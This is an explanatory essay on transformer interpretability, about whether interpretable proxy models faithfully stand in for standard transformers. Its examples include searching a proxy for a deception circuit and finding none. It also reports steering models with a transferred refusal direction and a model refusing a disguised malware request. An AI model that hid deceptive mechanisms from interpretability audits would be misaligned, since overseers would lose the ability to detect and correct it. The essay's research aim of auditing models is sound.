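# Interpretable transformer variants as proxies for standard transformers

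## How a standard transformer mixes information from tokens, positions and attention heads

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Transformers used as language models give a probability to every token that could come next. Designers choose the architecture, and training sets the weights, often many billions of numbers, without labeling what any of them does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights and intermediate values how a trained network gets from input to output.

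At each position in the text, a standard transformer keeps a single running vector. It adds to that vector information about which token is there, where the token is in the sequence, and whatever the attention heads bring over from other positions. This mixing makes the network hard to interpret. Researchers have built variants that keep these contributions separate, partly in the hope that studying a more readable model will teach them about standard transformers. How far such lessons carry over depends first on what the standard transformer does with the mixed information.

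### One sentence through one layer

This example runs the input "the cat sat" through a model small enough to work out by hand. The model has one layer with one attention head, and its vectors have two coordinates. It is decoder-only, like most language models, so each position can use only itself and the positions before it. The weights are arbitrary, chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

The model first looks up a vector for each input token in one table (the token embedding) and a vector for the token's position in another, then adds the two. The last three columns below are for the attention head, which comes next.

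| Token | Token embedding | Position vector | Sum | Key | Weight from "sat" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| cat | (0, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| sat | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 2 |

The mixing starts with the sum of the word and position vectors. Its first coordinate is 1 for both "the" and "cat", but that 1 comes from the word for "the" and from the position for "cat".

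The attention head multiplies each summed vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. In the toy example, each is a single number. The query and the key are the vector's second coordinate, and the value is its first. To predict what follows "sat", the model multiplies the query at "sat", which is 1, by the keys 0, 2 and 1. The softmax function exponentiates each of these scores and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so the head reads mostly from "cat". (In real models, queries and keys have more coordinates, often 64 or 128, and the score is their dot product divided by the square root of that number.) The full table of weights, with one row for each reading position, is the head's *attention pattern*.

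Averaging the values with these weights gives 0.09 × 1 + 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.24. A fourth matrix, the output projection, turns this number into a vector of the model's full width, here (0, 1.24). The model adds that vector to the one already at "sat", which gives (2, 1) + (0, 1.24) = (2, 2.24).

The feed-forward layer comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (each "neuron"), and multiplies by a second matrix. The toy model has one neuron, which subtracts the first coordinate from the second and outputs zero if the result is negative. At "sat" the neuron outputs 0.24, and the layer adds (0, 0.24) to the vector, giving (2, 2.48).

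Finally, the model computes one logit per vocabulary token by taking the dot product of this vector with that token's output vector. If the vocabulary is "on", "cat", "the" and "sat", with output vectors (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), the logits are 4.48, 2.48, 2 and 0. A softmax over these logits gives "on" a probability of about 81 per cent.

Real models stack dozens of such layers with many heads in each. They also apply *layer normalisation*, usually before each attention and feed-forward layer. This subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts the result by learned amounts. The toy model omits it because, with only two coordinates, the first two steps would turn nearly every vector into (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

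### The residual stream is a sum

The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; each layer reads from it through a linear map and writes to it by adding. After $L$ layers its content is therefore

$$h_L = e + p + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r} a_{k,r} + m_k\Big),$$

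where $e$ is the token embedding, $p$ the position vector, $a_{k,r}$ the output of head $r$ in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of that layer's feed-forward part. Most code stacks the results of a layer's heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which obscures the inner sum. Cutting that matrix into one block per head gives identical numbers.

The sum of the attention heads' outputs does not determine what each head added. If one head adds (1, 0) to the stream and another adds (0, 1), the stream holds (1, 1). It would also hold (1, 1) if each head added (0.5, 0.5), and infinitely many other pairs give the same sum. Later layers receive only the sum, so they behave identically in all these cases.

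Later layers receive only the sum, but a researcher can record each term while the model runs. In the toy model, the logit of 4.48 for "on" splits into 1 from the token "sat", 2 from its position, 1.24 from the head and 0.24 from the feed-forward layer. This technique is called direct logit attribution, and it goes back only one step. Of the head's 1.24, about 0.09 traces back to the word "the" and 1.15 to the positions of "cat" and "sat", but the attention weights behind those figures also depended on the tokens. In a model with 50 layers, each recorded term is a function of an earlier sum, whose terms are functions of still earlier sums.

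Nothing forces the contributions to overlap. A head writes into only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands, so heads could in principle keep out of one another's way. Elhage and colleagues expect space to be in heavy demand all the same. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also found hints that some heads and neurons free up room by writing the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. Nor do the coordinates help. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads or writes it, and get the same model, so a single coordinate has no meaning that the architecture guarantees. (The toy's coordinates are tidy only because the weights are arbitrary.)

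Layer normalisation complicates this sum somewhat. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that for any one input, most of the operation amounts to a linear map that a researcher can fold into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step divides by the standard deviation, which depends on the entire vector, so if one head writes something very large, every other contribution counts for less at the next read. Trained models seem able to do without layer normalisation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni (2025) removed it from every model in OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 family, and the largest model's prediction loss rose by only 0.03. Direct logit attribution is exact in the resulting models. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to intervening on components one by one, did not become significantly more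 accurate, so layer normalisation was probably not its main source of error.

Some recent models also no longer use the plain sum. With normalisation before each layer, the stream grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks, which the developers of the Kimi models call dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). They instead give each layer a weighted sum of the earlier outputs. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives a formula in which the weights come from a softmax over those outputs, with a learned query for each layer. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro among the models with this feature, and Tencent's Hy4 as one that carries four parallel streams. A weighted sum is still one vector, so its terms are just as hard to separate. "Standard transformer" here means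 the version with a single stream and equal weights.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

The computation inside a head falls into two parts. For the stream $x$, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the attention pattern $A$, which determines where the head reads. The value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which do not appear in $A$, form the *value path* and determine what the head moves from there. In the toy example, the pattern depended on second coordinates and the value path carried first coordinates, so the head selected "cat" by one property and moved a different one.

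Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two separately with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, save all the attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and layer normalisation is ignored, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

The split also limits what one head can do, because the attention pattern depends on both the source token and the current token, while the value path depends only on the source token. If a head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in" and "mind" more likely after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors when they read the weights of trained one-layer models.

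The mixing affects both parts, because both take the summed stream as input. For the first layer, *CRoPE* (2026) writes the score between positions $m$ and $n$ as $(x_m + p_m)^\top W_q^\top W_k (x_n + p_n)$, where $x$ is now the token embedding and $p$ the position vector. Multiplying out the brackets gives four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. A high attention weight on the preceding word could come from any of them. The number of products grows quickly with depth. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, the input to a head in the last layer is a sum of 145 vectors (the token embedding, the position vector, and the outputs of 132 heads and 11 feed-forward layers). The head's score, before normalisation, is a sum of 145², or 21,025, products.

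### Composition and the induction head

Two heads *compose* when the later one uses the earlier one's output. That output can enter the later head's queries, keys or values, which gives query, key and value composition. Query and key composition change which positions the later head attends to. Value composition changes what information it moves, and in effect combines two moves into one. For example, if both heads copy from the previous token, together they copy from two tokens back.

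The best-known example is the *induction head*, which continues a pattern that has occurred before in the text. Given A B C A B, it raises the probability of C. Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in a two-layer, attention-only model:

1. A head in the first layer reads, at every position, from the position just before. At C it therefore adds a vector that amounts to "the token before this one was B".
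2. At the second B, the induction head in the next layer forms a query that matches "preceded by B".
3. The key at C contains the first head's output, so the score there is high and the head reads from C.
4. The value path copies the identity of C and raises its logit.

Step 3 is key composition, without which the induction head would have nothing to match. The researchers gave the model the same sequence of random tokens three times, so that ordinary word statistics were useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. Their first diagram of the connections understated the amount of composition. Chris Olah, a co-author, later traced this to a software bug and reported that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. According to Barez and colleagues, the mechanism spreads over more components in larger models but still works by matching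 on what came before.

### Circuits and ablation

The previous-token head, the induction head and the connection between them form a *circuit*, a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers usually check such a claim by *ablation*. They replace a component's output with something uninformative, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and measure what changes.

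Ablating the head in the toy model leaves (2, 1) at "sat". The neuron's input is now negative, so it outputs zero, and the logit for "on" falls from 4.48 to 3. This drop of 1.48 is larger than the head's direct contribution of 1.24 because the rest of the head's effect ran through the feed-forward layer. A list of direct contributions leaves out such indirect effects, so it can't replace an experiment.

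Ablation can also target a type of path. Elhage and colleagues held all attention patterns fixed in their two-layer model, removed only the contributions that passed through value composition, and found that the loss hardly changed.

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything else is ablated. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. So the circuit identified for a behaviour tends to be an approximation, even when researchers study a single model directly.

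### Position added or rotated

So far position has been a vector that the model adds at the start, as in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most open models since about 2022 use rotary position encoding instead, as Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, documents. It adds nothing to the stream. Inside each head, the model rotates the query and the key by an angle proportional to their positions, pair of coordinates by pair of coordinates, with a different speed for each pair. For one pair with speed $\theta$, the score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

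$$(R_{m\theta}\, q)^\top (R_{n\theta}\, k) = q^\top R_{(n-m)\theta}\, k,$$

so only the distance between them counts. With a speed of 30 degrees and both $q$ and $k$ equal to (1, 0), positions 5 and 3 give a score of cos 60° = 0.5, and so do positions 105 and 103. Values usually stay unrotated.

"The position contribution" refers to different things in the two designs. In GPT-2 it is a term in the stream, which any head can read into its queries, keys or values and any feed-forward layer can use. In a rotary model such as Llama it is an adjustment to the scores inside each head. The stream has no position term to isolate, although heads that read by distance can still add positional information to it indirectly. Elhage and colleagues note that models with position vectors in the stream have a second way to build an induction head. An earlier head copies the position vector of the first B,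 and the later head uses it, shifted by one place, as a query. Rotary models lack the position vector that this method requires.

Rotary position embeddings don't fully separate content from position either. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) shows that a token's content can change the distance at which a head's attention score peaks, because each coordinate pair of a query or key has an angle as well as a magnitude, and the angle shifts the peak.

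Current models vary more in how they encode position. DeepSeek-V3 rotates only part of each query and key. Li lists Kimi K3 as using no explicit position encoding; it gets information about token order from its recurrent layers. Several designs from late 2026 in Raschka's catalogue, including Marin's base model and Domyn Edge, use rotation in the layers that attend only to nearby text and no position encoding in the layers that attend to all of it.

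### Why study a different model

In principle, a researcher could expand a trained transformer into all its paths and read them. Elhage and colleagues did this for a one-layer attention-only model. A single head's expanded value path contained about 2.5 billion numbers, one for every pair of tokens in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. They compare the result to a large database, since the algorithm is fully understandable but there is far too much data for anyone to hold in mind. Feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, can't be expanded in the same way because they include a nonlinear step.

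A model can be made readable by construction. If its architecture stores token information and attention outputs in separate places, a researcher can look up which of them a head used without sorting through 21,025 products. But this model, the *proxy*, is a different network from the *target model* that people want to understand, and two networks can produce the same output by different internal steps. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. In their example, researchers search the proxy for circuits that produce deception and find none, but the target may still have one.

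## What it takes for one model to stand in for another

*Fidelity* is the degree to which a proxy agrees with its target model. A fidelity score means little unless readers know what the researchers compared and on which inputs. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) include both in their definition in *Surrogate Fidelity*.

Language models that give similar answers often differ in which sentences of the prompt affect those answers. In one study, researchers tested eleven models as stand-ins for one another on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For the median pair, the models' answers (measured as the log-odds of one answer over the other) had a squared correlation of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how far each model's answer moved. The median squared correlation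 for these shifts was 0.45, and every pair had a lower squared correlation for the shifts than for the answers.

### Three origins of a proxy

The closest proxy is the target itself with its weights rewritten in another form, such as a layer's output matrix split into one block per head. An exact rewriting guarantees the same output on every input, so there is no need to measure how well the outputs match. It guarantees the same internal steps only if one can undo the rewriting step by step. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and the result by a second matrix $W_2$, the single matrix $W_2W_1$ computes the same function but removes the hidden layer. An exact rewriting can also be hard to interpret. The value path that Elhage and colleagues expanded was exact but still far too large to read.

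Other proxies are derived from the target by simplifying it or training it further. Baroni's GPT-2 models without layer normalisation are one example. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes another, called a "replacement model". It replaces the target's feed-forward layers with a wide network, with few units active at once, trained to reproduce those layers' outputs. For an 18-layer target, the best version chose the same next token as the target on half of the test prompts. A derived proxy is guaranteed to match the target only in the parts left unchanged. Elsewhere, the match is only as close as training made it, on inputs like those in the training data.

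Ameisen and colleagues can eliminate the remaining differences between the two models' outputs and activations for one prompt at a time by freezing the attention patterns and adding the missing error back at each layer. But they warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. They compare the match to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate farther away. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies compounded over the following layers.

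The third origin is separate training. The proxy has its own architecture and random starting weights, and shares at most the training data and task with the target. Most separated architectures are of this kind. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes a language model with a frozen token stream, a copy of the input token embeddings that no layer changes. Its validation loss was 2.66, against 2.58 for a single-stream version. The design guarantees that the original token can still be read at the proxy's last layer, but guarantees nothing about the inside of any target. Similar losses are little evidence that the two models work the same way inside, since a loss is an average over tokens and two models can reach the same average with different mistakes.

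Some projects train a proxy from scratch while also fitting it to an existing model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers from scratch with nearly all weights held at zero. In a preliminary experiment, they also trained such a model alongside an existing dense target, using learned maps ("bridges") to translate activations between the two at every layer. The sparse model was thus trained partly to agree with the target, so how well it agrees depends on how well the training worked.

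### Four levels of agreement

Two models can match in their outputs, their attention patterns, their representations (the vectors they compute along the way) or their causal mechanism (which internal steps produce a behaviour and what each step does). They can match in any one of the first three without matching in the others.

Two models can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the sequence 1 to 10. The other two look for duplicates, which is enough because the vocabulary contains only those ten numbers. The researchers turned each algorithm into 100 different transformers, and all 600 were right at least 96 per cent of the time,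 so a test set alone would hardly distinguish the two methods. The methods would give different answers on some lists if other numbers were allowed. In a version with three numbers, the list 5, 1, 2 has no duplicates, so the duplicate-checker accepts it, while the sorter compares 1, 2, 5 with 1, 2, 3 and rejects it.

Outputs can also match while representations differ. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for networks with two linear layers. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

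$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1,$$

so one can stretch and rotate the hidden layer at will and let the second layer undo it. They illustrate the freedom with a network that places items in a hierarchy. They chose weights for which the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant, with no change in the output. The reverse also holds. Keep the hidden layer, change the weights that read it, and the same representations serve a different function.

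Two models can have the same attention pattern and still make different predictions. Suppose the head in the toy model that read "the cat sat" wrote (0, −1.24) to the stream instead of (0, 1.24). The attention pattern would be identical, with two thirds of the weight on "cat", but the most likely next token would be "the" instead of "on". Chlenski and colleagues measured something similar in real models. The open models they tested spread attention over the prompt in nearly the same way (a median squared correlation of 0.90), but one model's attention was almost useless for predicting which sentences mattered to another model's answer (a median of 0.002).

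Two models can carry the same information in their representations without either model using it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained a linear classifier on one model's internal vectors to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied it to other models, where it was right 66 per cent of the time. Deleting the information that such classifiers rely on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. This is a weak test because the shared signal was faint; always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9 per cent. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result in a single recurrent puzzle-solving model. Many facts about a Sudoku or a maze were easy to decode from its activations, but deleting them often had little more effect than deleting random directions.

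There is also good evidence that models can share representations that affect behaviour. In many chat models, adding a particular vector, the refusal direction, to the residual stream makes the model refuse harmless requests. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred this direction between models using a linear map fitted on the two models' activations for the same prompts. Across 100 ordered pairs of models, a map fitted on ordinary questions produced 54 per cent of the effect of the target model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102 per cent. Random directions produced at most 1 per cent, and a map fitted only on mathematics problems produced 2 per cent, so the result depended heavily on which prompts were used to fit the map. The experiment did not test circuits, so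 two models could respond alike to the refusal direction and still compute it with different heads.

### The proxy argument

Anyone who finds a circuit in a proxy and draws a conclusion about the target relies on an argument like this:

1. The proxy produces the behaviour by mechanism M.
2. The proxy agrees with the target in respect X.
3. Models that agree in respect X share their mechanism for this behaviour.
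4. So the target produces the behaviour by M.

Premise 1 concerns only the proxy, and a readable architecture helps most here. Ablations support the premise, but they can mislead about what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (the operation the component performs). In its example from neuroscience, briefly silencing one of a zebra finch's song regions disrupts singing at once, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. Language models also partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head. Researchers can better support premise 1 by first stating the supposed operation, then deriving what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. If the effects appear somewhere other than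 predicted, the premise fails.

Premise 2 has to be tested by measurement, and measured agreement can be misleadingly high. Much of the agreement on BoolQ answers arose because the models tended to answer correctly. The median of 0.72 fell to 0.50 among questions whose correct answer is "true" and to 0.41 among those whose correct answer is "false", close to the 0.43 for the deleted sentences in both groups. Similarity between representations also needs a baseline. Usama and Chang found a higher average similarity score among untrained models with random weights (0.86) than among trained ones (0.61). A high score can therefore reflect the architecture and the input more than what the models learned.

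The argument depends mainly on premise 3. If X is agreement in outputs, premise 2 is easy to check, but the sorting and duplicate-checking networks are a counterexample to premise 3. If X is agreement in causal mechanism, premise 3 is true by definition, but to establish premise 2 researchers would have to work out how the target produces the behaviour, and then they would no longer need the proxy. If X is agreement in attention patterns or representations, which lies between these extremes, premise 3 is an empirical generalisation that could hold for some behaviours and fail for others.

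Supporting premise 3 requires ruling out rival explanations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a proxy task justifies a stronger conclusion only when it rules out other internal explanations that would have succeeded too. The same applies to proxy models. Biologists who extrapolate from animals to humans also have to judge, with limited knowledge of the target, whether a model is suitable. *Models and mechanisms* proposes *comparative process tracing* for this problem, which compares the two mechanisms at the stages where they are most likely to differ. For transformers, that would mean a few well-chosen interventions on the target instead of a full analysis. Sun and Toneva have also proposed a formal test of whether two models share a mechanism.

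How a proxy was made affects how much of this work remains. If it is a reversible rewriting of the standard model, premise 3 is true by construction, because every step in one has a known counterpart in the other. A derived proxy shares an origin with the standard model, which is a reason to expect the same mechanisms in both, though further training may have replaced them. A separately trained proxy has neither advantage, so the case for it depends on the comparisons.

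### What an architecture can compute and what training finds

A proof that two architectures are equally expressive is not enough to establish premise 3. Such a proof shows that for every model of one kind, there are weights that give a model of the other kind the same outputs. It does not show that training would find those weights, or that two models with the same outputs use the same mechanism.

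This difference also exists among ordinary language models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies that Sun and Toneva draw on found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit for this task. The Pythia models, another family of standard transformers, consistently use a different circuit, though no one supposes they are unable to compute what GPT-2 computes.

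The constraint that makes a proxy readable can also change what it learns. Gao and colleagues hold weights at zero partly to discourage the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. If dense models do spread concepts that way, the sparse model is discouraged from learning the same solution. Freezing a token stream could have a similar effect. In a standard transformer, a layer can erase token information to make room for something else, but a layer cannot erase a frozen stream and does not need to, because the model already has room for other information.

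Both kinds of training could still end at the same solution, and Braun and colleagues show what could cause this. In their two-layer linear networks, most solutions allow almost any arrangement of inputs in the hidden layer. But among the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, the training data alone determine how similar any two inputs are in that layer. Solutions that are robust to small random changes in the weights must also have representations that reflect the task. Two training procedures that both favour small weights or robustness may therefore produce similar hidden representations. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear ones gave similar results.

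Experiments are needed to determine whether one transformer can stand in for another. These experiments need a *seed baseline*, which is the similarity between two models with the target's architecture trained from different random starting points. We can't reasonably expect a proxy to resemble the target more closely than these two models resemble each other.

### Finding a circuit and failing to find one

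Suppose researchers find a deception circuit in a proxy. They don't yet know whether the target has one, but they can use the circuit to predict which kind of head should matter in the target, on which prompts, and what should happen when that head is ablated. If experiments on the target confirm these predictions, the finding no longer depends on the proxy.

If researchers search the proxy for a deception circuit and find nothing, they have no corresponding experiment to run. To conclude that the target has no such circuit, they would need every deception mechanism in the target to have a counterpart in the proxy, and they would need to have searched the proxy completely. This requires far more than a match on one circuit. In the task with ten numbers, a researcher could search a duplicate-checking proxy thoroughly, correctly report that it contains no sorting step, and wrongly conclude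 that the target doesn't sort either.

Barez and colleagues discuss the proxy fidelity problem and conclude that if researchers search a proxy for a mechanism and don't find it, they can say only that they didn't find it in the proxy, which is little use as a safety guarantee. A proxy may also contain circuits that the target lacks, which would cause the opposite error. They suggest using interchange interventions, in which researchers replace an internal value with its value on another input and check whether proxy and target respond alike. The same comparison could serve as a training objective for more faithful proxies. They also hope for a theorem that would bound how far a proxy's internal computation can depart from the target's, given how well it reconstructs the target's activations.

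Even a proxy built from the target can miss a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware, disguised with scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. In the replacement model, almost everything active on the scrambled words was uninterpreted error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. In another test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". Their graph showed that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. Their method holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs omit the matching step of an induction head and contain no key composition.

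Failing to find a mechanism in the proxy is stronger evidence that the standard transformer lacks it when the proxy is an exact, reversible rewriting of that transformer and the search covers the whole proxy. The evidence is also stronger when there is independent reason to think that a behaviour has only one possible mechanism.

### What an imperfect proxy is good for

Engineers have long used models they know are wrong in some respects. To estimate the drag on a 100-metre ship travelling at 10 metres per second, they can tow a four-metre model at 2 metres per second. At that speed the model makes waves in the right proportion to its length. Friction with the water scales differently, so they calculate it separately. Engineers can trust the model for waves because the theory specifies which quantity has to match and which part of the drag needs a correction.

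Biology usually has no such theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), biologists think of model organisms as experimental tools, while philosophers increasingly ask how they represent other systems. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that theoretical models rely on explicit, known analogies with their targets, whereas researchers who study organisms such as the fruit fly extrapolate empirically, often on the basis of shared ancestry. A rewritten transformer resembles the theoretical model, and a derived one resembles the fly. A separately trained proxy is more like a bat studied for what it might reveal about birds. Bats and birds evolved flight independently, so a finding about the bat's wing is only a hypothesis about the bird's and needs to be checked there.

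A proxy's circuits can be a valuable source of hypotheses about standard transformers, just as Hu and colleagues describe a mechanism found in a model as, first of all, a source of hypotheses about the world outside it. Gao and colleagues provide the clearest case. Their sparse model had to decide whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. They found that one head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and that a later head checks whether the average is high enough. The average shrinks as the text grows, so the circuit implied that a long nested list would make the model close only one bracket. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Other mechanisms might fail on long lists too, so the shared mistake doesn't prove that dense models count brackets by averaging. But the circuit led the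 researchers to discover a weakness in dense models that they would otherwise have had little reason to test for.

The bridges allowed a more direct test. In the sparse model, one channel records whether a string opened with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers altered that channel and translated the change into the dense target model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect in the expected direction.

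A proxy can be informative on some inputs even when researchers cannot inspect the target model. Chlenski and colleagues used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage had most influenced OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the guess was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent by chance and 63 per cent for a simple count of shared words. On the remaining prompts, it was right 47 per cent of the time. The researchers sorted the prompts using only Qwen's behaviour, so a researcher could tell in advance where the proxy was more likely to be right.

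## Rewriting a transformer so that its contributions stay separate

The most direct way to keep contributions apart is to give each one its own coordinates. A *disentangled transformer* has only attention layers, and it appends each head's output to the hidden vector instead of adding it. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced the idea. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) formalised it and proved that a disentangled transformer can compute exactly what a standard attention-only transformer computes. Several later papers cite that proof as grounds for studying the disentangled form instead of the standard one.

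### Appending instead of adding

The model's input at each position is two *one-hot* vectors joined together, each containing a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The first identifies the token and the second its place in the sequence. For a vocabulary of $S$ tokens and sequences of up to $T$ positions, the joined vector has $S+T$ coordinates. The model has no learned embeddings to mix the token and position information.

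Each head has a single matrix $A$ in place of its query and key matrices. This loses nothing, because the attention score depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The head also has no value path. It averages the complete vectors at the positions it attends to, and the model appends that average as it stands. With $m$ heads in layer $\ell$, the vector at position $i$ becomes

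$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = \Big[\tilde h_i^{(\ell-1)},\ \sum_{j\le i}\alpha^{(1)}_{ij}\,\tilde h_j^{(\ell-1)},\ \dots,\ \sum_{j\le i}\alpha^{(m)}_{ij}\,\tilde h_j^{(\ell-1)}\Big],$$

where the weights $\alpha^{(r)}_{ij}$ are the softmax over $j$ of the scores $\tilde h_i^\top A_r \tilde h_j$, computed from the previous layer's vectors. After the last layer, one output matrix turns the long vector into logits. That matrix takes over the work of all the value paths.

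The toy model that read "the cat sat", here without its feed-forward neuron, has four tokens in its vocabulary and three input positions, so each vector starts with seven coordinates. In the head's matrix $A$, the row for "sat" contains 0 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sat", and every entry involving a position is zero. One can therefore see from the weights that this head chooses where to read by token alone. At "sat", the appended block contains 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 for the three tokens, and the same three numbers for the three positions. The output matrix's row for "on" gives weight 1 to the token "sat" and 2 to the third position. Within the appended block, it gives 1 to "the", 1 to the second position and 2 to the third. The logit is 1 + 2 + 0.09 + 0.67 + 0.48 = 4.24. The standard version produces the same logit, but there the last three terms appear only as their sum, 1.24.

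### The equivalence theorem

Nichani and colleagues prove that for any attention-only transformer, whatever its width, there is a disentangled transformer with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every input. Conversely, any disentangled transformer can be matched by a standard one with the same number of layers and heads, if the standard transformer's residual stream is as wide as the disentangled vector at the last layer.

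The proof of the first half constructs, for each layer, a matrix that converts the long vector back into the ordinary stream. Let $E$ and $P$ be the standard model's token and position tables, and let $V_r = W_O W_V$ be the value path of head $r$. Define

$$Z_0 = [\,E \;\; P\,], \qquad Z_\ell = [\,Z_{\ell-1} \;\; V_1 Z_{\ell-1} \;\; \cdots \;\; V_m Z_{\ell-1}\,].$$

The claim is that $h^{(\ell)} = Z_\ell\,\tilde h^{(\ell)}$ at every position.

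1. It holds at the start, because $Z_0$ applied to the two one-hot vectors adds the token embedding to the position vector.
2. Suppose it holds before layer $\ell$, and set $A_r = Z_{\ell-1}^\top W_Q^\top W_K Z_{\ell-1}$ for each head. The scores are then the same numbers in both models, so the attention patterns are identical.
3. With identical patterns, the standard head's average is $Z_{\ell-1}$ times the disentangled head's average. Applying $V_r$ gives the head's usual output.
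4. Adding these outputs to the old stream is the same as multiplying the longer vector by $Z_\ell$, so the claim holds after layer $\ell$ as well.

Multiplying the standard output matrix by $Z_L$ finishes the construction. The rewritten model has the same outputs as the original, every head keeps its attention pattern, and a known matrix recovers the original's residual stream after each layer. A circuit found in the rewritten model is therefore also a circuit in the original.

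Storing contributions separately shows where each one came from, but it can make a contribution look more important than it is. Suppose one head writes (1, 0) to the standard stream and a later head cancels it by writing (−1, 0), as Elhage and colleagues suspect some heads do to free up room. The disentangled vector keeps both heads' outputs in separate blocks, so the cancellation shows up only in the weights that read those blocks.

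The second half of the theorem is easier to prove, but the proof uses an unusual standard transformer. Its residual stream has as many coordinates as the final disentangled vector, and all but the first $S+T$ start at zero. Each head's value path copies the head's average into a block that is still zero, so adding the average has the same effect as appending it. The heads' queries and keys are also as wide as the vectors the heads read.

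A researcher who trains a disentangled transformer from scratch relies on this second half, but the counterpart it provides is very different from GPT-2. When $A$ comes from a real head with 64-dimensional queries and keys, its rank is at most 64, so it can be built from 64 pairs of vectors. When $A$ is trained directly, it can have any rank its size allows. A standard model can therefore always be rewritten as a disentangled one, but most disentangled models can't be produced by rewriting a standard model of ordinary width.

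The theorem also assumes that the model adds position vectors at the input and has no layer normalisation or feed-forward layers. The absence of feed-forward layers matters most, because the proof splits a sum into its terms and a nonlinear function of a sum does not split that way. In the toy model, the neuron receives (2, 2.24) at "sat" and outputs 0.24. If it received the token part (0, 1), the position part (2, 0) and the head's part (0, 1.24) separately, it would output 1, 0 and 1.24, which add up to 2.24.

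### How wide the vector becomes

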